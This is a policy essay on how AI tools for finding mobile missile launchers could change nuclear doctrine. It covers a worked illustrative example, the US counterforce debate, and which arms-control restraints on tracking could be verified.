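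### How a new capability can change a doctrine

A state may buy technology to suit its doctrine, but new technology may also lead it to change that doctrine. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, which opens a set of articles on emerging technologies, describe how conventional weapons could tempt a state to attack an enemy's nuclear forces. Such an attack used to require nuclear weapons, which made nuclear retaliation likely. An attacker with good sensors and accurate conventional missiles might hope that its enemy would hesitate to reply with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its nuclear force.

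Accuracy also makes nuclear counterforce more tempting. Press explains that a very accurate warhead can destroy a hardened target by exploding in the air, which produces little or no fallout, whereas Cold War weapons had to explode on the ground. A president who would have rejected a strike that killed millions might consider one that seemed likely to kill far fewer.

In China, a new capability may have changed a defensive policy. Acton reports that a 2013 edition of an officially approved Chinese military textbook said that China could now launch on warning. A state has to ride out an attack unless it has sensors that can warn of one. But China's leaders may have decided to change the policy first and ordered the sensors for that reason.

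AI could make this kind of drift easier because it often arrives as an update to a system a state already has. A navy that wants to hunt submarines needs ships and a large budget, which politicians have to debate. But analysts who watch a rival's army might discover that their new software also finds the rival's nuclear launchers. Planners could then add those launchers to a target list before any leader had decided to adopt counterforce.

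### A procedure for assessing an AI system

An analyst can combine these points in six steps:

1. Establish the state's actual posture from the weapons it builds, how ready it keeps them and what it practises.
2. Identify the task the AI would help with.
3. Find out which part of the task the AI does, and how reliable it was in tests that resembled wartime conditions.
4. Identify the limits that better AI would not remove, such as sensor coverage, flight time and the number of weapons.
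5. Work out which countermeasures the rival has and what they would cost.
6. Estimate what the rival will believe about the system, which may be quite different from the truth.

Suppose a state has developed software that spots mobile launchers in satellite images, and its rival has 100 such launchers. The state plans to limit damage in a nuclear war, and its posture fits this plan because it has 1,000 accurate warheads that it can fire quickly. It wants its planners to use the software to locate the launchers during a war.

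In tests, the software found 95% of the launchers in the images. Human analysts working alone found 30% in time for a strike. But the satellites have only 75% of the launchers in view, and because launchers move while missiles are in flight, a strike destroys only 80% of those that the state finds. All of these figures are invented. Multiplying them gives the average results of an attack:

| Case | Share of visible launchers found | Launchers destroyed | Launchers surviving |
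|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts alone | 30% | 18 | 82 |
| The software | 95% | 57 | 43 |
| Perfect software | 100% | 60 | 40 |
| The software, after the rival improves its disguises | 60% | 36 | 64 |

The software makes a big difference at first, but perfecting it would let the attacker destroy only three more launchers. The rival could cancel that gain by building eight more launchers. The rival's disguises would save 21 launchers and would probably be much cheaper. In every case, the number of survivors is far above the ten warheads that Glaser and Fetter used as the threshold for meaningful damage limitation.

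The rival doesn't know most of this. If it has heard only that the software scored 95% in a test, it may conclude that an attack would leave it with five launchers instead of 43. It might then adopt launch on warning, which would put the software's owner in more danger than before. The owner would miss this danger if it counted only the launchers it could destroy.

Now suppose the owner is committed to retaliation only. It has 60 warheads on submarines, all aimed at cities and industry. It uses the software to check its own camouflage and to see whether the rival is dispersing its launchers, which might be an early sign of war. If it used all 60 warheads to attack the launchers, it would destroy about 48. The rival would still have 52, and the owner would have no warheads left to deter a reply. The rival can roughly count the owner's warheads and see that such an attack would make no sense.

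Even so, the rival may feel threatened. If the owner also has several hundred accurate conventional missiles, it could fire those at the launchers and keep its nuclear warheads in reserve. It could also pass the launchers' locations to an ally with a bigger arsenal. A new government could abandon the retaliation-only doctrine in a day, while the rival might need ten years to build a force that the software couldn't find. The owner could promise to look only at day-old images, which would reveal a large dispersal but be too old to guide a strike. However, the rival would have no way to check that promise.

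The rival's best evidence is therefore which weapons the owner lacks. An owner with few accurate missiles, no large missile defence and no heavily armed ally is much less threatening than one with all three, even if both use the same software.

### The American dispute over counterforce

This procedure can help test the arguments in a policy dispute that has become more urgent as China's arsenal grows. Lieber and Press, who argue that technology has made nuclear forces easier to destroy, favour strong American counterforce and oppose deep cuts. Kroenig and Rosenstein (2025), in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, want the United States to deploy more warheads and new regional weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time. *Trump's Nuclear Review* (MIT Center for International Studies, 2026), an article by experts from both parties, supports modest growth, starting with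 warheads from the reserve stockpile.

#### Why equal cuts may be less safe

Press argues that equal cuts used to be safe because they removed targets along with the weapons needed to hit them. Suppose two states each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker uses two warheads on each silo. The attacker can hit only half of the other state's silos, and the same is true if both states cut to 100 missiles.

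The result changes if each state also has 200 conventional missiles accurate enough to destroy a silo, and again fires two at each target. An attack would still leave 400 silos intact if each side had 1,000, but none if each had 100. Press therefore thinks that deep, equal cuts could leave both sides vulnerable. This is a good argument against cutting nuclear weapons while ignoring conventional ones, though a state that scrapped its silos and kept its submarines would be much less vulnerable.

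Friedman and colleagues wanted the United States to rely on submarines alone. Press considers that an unwise gamble because a breakthrough in tracking could turn the safest part of an arsenal into the most vulnerable, and its owner might not notice. He recommends a mixture of mobile and hardened weapons, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once. He thinks a state with such a force can avoid both launch on warning and a major build-up. Supporters of minimum deterrence could accept most of this advice about protecting a force, but they disagree with Lieber and Press about whether the United States should be able to destroy other countries' forces.

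#### Arms racing and haste

Acton makes the fullest recent case against counterforce. Enemy nuclear weapons are the most numerous targets on the American target list, so they largely determine how many weapons the United States thinks it needs. If China builds more, American planners want more, which gives China and Russia a reason to add to their arsenals. He thinks the United States would do badly in such an arms race. It could deploy about 1,000 more warheads fairly quickly from its reserves, but further large increases would probably have to wait until the early 2040s. The new Sentinel missile is already 81% over its original budget.

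Acton also thinks counterforce makes a rival more likely to act in haste, because a rival that fears for its weapons may use a few of them to frighten the United States into stopping. He is especially worried by "limited counterforce strikes", which a study group convened by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory endorsed in 2023. An attack on a handful of silos might be meant as a warning, but the other side could easily mistake it for the start of a disarming strike, as the study group acknowledged.

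AI strengthens the argument that counterforce encourages arms racing, because a rival can't see how good the software is and may prepare for the worst. But AI also strengthens the case for counterforce if it does help to find launchers. The Livermore group accepted that counterforce could not prevent destruction on an unacceptable scale, but saw moral value in saving some lives. Acton replies that counterforce makes a large nuclear war more likely, so it puts more lives at risk than it saves.

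If counterforce would reduce deaths in a nuclear war by a fraction s, it saves lives on average only if it multiplies the chance of war by less than 1 / (1 − s). Suppose that reducing the surviving launchers from 82 to 43 would cut deaths by 20%. Counterforce would then save lives on average if it raised the chance of war by less than a quarter, for example from 4% to less than 5%. If AI increased the reduction in deaths to 50%, counterforce would save lives on average as long as it less than doubled the chance of war.

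Nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war precisely enough to settle the matter. Kroenig would expect clear American superiority to lower it. If he is right, counterforce would save lives both by making war less likely and by reducing deaths if war happened. Better AI can raise s, but a rival can respond with disguises, which lower s again, or with launch on warning, which raises the chance of war. The case for counterforce is much stronger against a rival that can do neither, such as a poor country with few missiles and no warning satellites.

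#### Credibility and morality

Critics of minimum deterrence say that threats against cities are hard to believe and immoral. If Russia used one small nuclear weapon against an army base in Poland, an American president would be very unlikely to destroy Moscow, knowing that Russia could then destroy Washington. This criticism is strongest where a state has promised to defend allies. It is much weaker for a state that wants only to deter an all-out attack on its own territory, because such an attack would already have destroyed much of what the state had to lose.

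Supporters of counterforce hope that a president who could limit the damage to American cities would be more willing to take risks for an ally. AI helps this argument only if the president trusts the software, and perhaps only if the ally and the enemy believe the president trusts it. Acton doubts that more weapons would reassure allies for long, because their real worry is whether the United States would use its weapons to defend them, and owning more can't prove that it would.

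There are also moral arguments on both sides. Accurate warheads that can explode in the air have weakened Admiral Burke's claim that attacks on military bases would kill more people than attacks on cities. But Acton points out that many counterforce targets, such as leaders' bunkers, are in or near cities, so a large counterforce attack would still kill an enormous number of people.

#### A mixed doctrine

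Acton proposes aiming American nuclear weapons only at conventional forces and the industries that support a war. The United States would announce that it no longer targeted enemy nuclear forces, command systems or leaders. It already says that it does not intentionally target civilians. If it were losing a war over Taiwan, it might strike Chinese warships first, then ports and airfields, and later power stations and oil refineries. The purpose would be to frighten China into stopping, which would take far fewer weapons than destroying its forces. The plan combines parts of counterforce and countervalue, and gives a president more believable options than an attack on cities would.

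If carried out in full, the plan would be no more humane than the alternatives. Acton accepts that a full attack on these targets would destroy the enemy as a functioning state, and that a large nuclear war would leave hundreds of millions dead or dying.

The plan would reduce the demand for AI, since ports and refineries don't move, but the United States would still want to find China's conventional missiles. Acton's earlier paper warns that American intelligence might mistake a nuclear-armed DF-26 for a conventional one, and software looking for conventional DF-26s would find the nuclear ones too. Like the rival in the example, China would face an adversary that promised not to attack its nuclear forces but knew where many of them were.

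Some of the benefits wouldn't depend on China believing the promise. If the United States no longer aimed at Chinese silos, it wouldn't need to add warheads whenever China added silos. Acton expects that this restraint would slowly persuade China and Russia that the change was real. That hope is reasonable, but persuading them would take years, and a crisis might come sooner.

### Which restraints could work

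New START was the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, as Lowther and Cimbala note, and replacing it will be hard. The Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) summarises a February 2026 speech by Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, who said that any future agreement must cover Russia's whole arsenal and China's build-up. Acton argues that as long as the United States wants to target both countries' nuclear forces, it will not accept the same limit as each of them, and that neither Russia nor China will accept a lower limit than the United States.

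Measures that don't limit the number of weapons may be easier to agree on. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) makes nine proposals, six of them for transparency and confidence-building, meaning steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They include advance notice of missile launches and zones around high-altitude satellites where other countries' spacecraft would not go. SIPRI suggests hotlines for incidents involving AI, statements by each state on how it uses AI in its nuclear forces, and a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons.

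Limits on tracking would reduce the danger more, because they address the fear that causes much of it. Acton asks American planners to consider keeping surveillance aircraft away from areas where Russian and Chinese mobile missiles patrol, and not trailing missile submarines near their home ports. The answers below are judgements about how these and other possible restraints would work.

| Restraint | Could a rival check it? | Who would give up most? |
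|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of missile launches | Yes: satellites and radars detect launches | Nobody gives up much |
| Hotlines for AI incidents | It can test the line, but not whether the answers are true | Nobody gives up much |
| National statements on nuclear uses of AI | Hardly | Secretive states, if they are honest |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Partly: it may see a large drone, but not the software or the warhead | Russia, because of Poseidon |
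| Keeping aircraft away from launcher patrol areas | Mostly, though it might miss a stealthy drone | The United States |
| Not trailing missile submarines | Poorly: a good trailing submarine goes unnoticed | The United States |
| Limit on the number of radar satellites | Yes, but not how their owners use the images | The United States and commercial operators |
| Limit on tracking software | No | The United States and China |

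The restraints that are easiest to check tend to reassure a frightened state the least. Notice of a missile test might prevent a false alarm, but it doesn't make launchers safer. A promise not to trail submarines could greatly reassure Russia or China if they believed it, but they would have trouble checking it, and one secret violation could put a whole fleet at risk.

Communication during a crisis can be too slow. According to SIPRI, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. No hotline call would have helped in that time. India and Pakistan could gain more by agreeing beforehand which types of missile will never carry nuclear warheads, or which bases they will not attack.

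SIPRI therefore also looks at rules for behaviour, which don't require states to give up any technology. Its models are a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies, and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. A modern version could set a minimum distance between underwater drones and missile submarines. But a state would not want to reveal its submarine's position by complaining that a drone was too close. Such rules would work better for ships, aircraft and drones that both sides can see.

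Limits on satellites face another difficulty, because states also use satellites to verify arms control. A treaty that capped mobile launchers would depend on each side being able to count the other's. The solution is to limit how often a state can photograph them. One picture a month is enough to count launchers but almost useless for attacking them. A cap on the number of radar satellites could create long gaps between pictures, and anyone with a good telescope or radar can check such a cap by counting objects in orbit. However, companies already sell radar images, so the cap would have to cover commercial satellites too. Otherwise, a state could buy the images it had agreed not to collect.

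A ban on all military AI is also unrealistic. *AI and Arms Control* considers it infeasible because AI has so many civilian uses, but sees some hope for rules about particular uses. States have so far kept to a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. Blinding lasers were a narrow category of weapon that armies could do without. Software that finds launchers is much more valuable in war and is hard to separate from software that finds tanks.

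The uneven effect of limits on tracking is as big an obstacle as verification. Most limits would bind the United States more than Russia or China, because it has more of the satellites, submarines and aircraft used for tracking. The United States would presumably want something in return, such as a limit on China's silos. China might ask for limits on American missile defences, which Acton expects the United States to refuse.

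That leaves steps a state could take alone because they serve its own interests. The United States could keep its aircraft away from Russian launchers during a crisis if it decided that frightening Russia was more dangerous than losing some intelligence. It could reverse the decision within hours, which makes the step easy to try but gives Russia little lasting reassurance. Acton admits that such restraint would also make it harder to fight a conventional war, and thinks assessing these drawbacks properly requires classified information.
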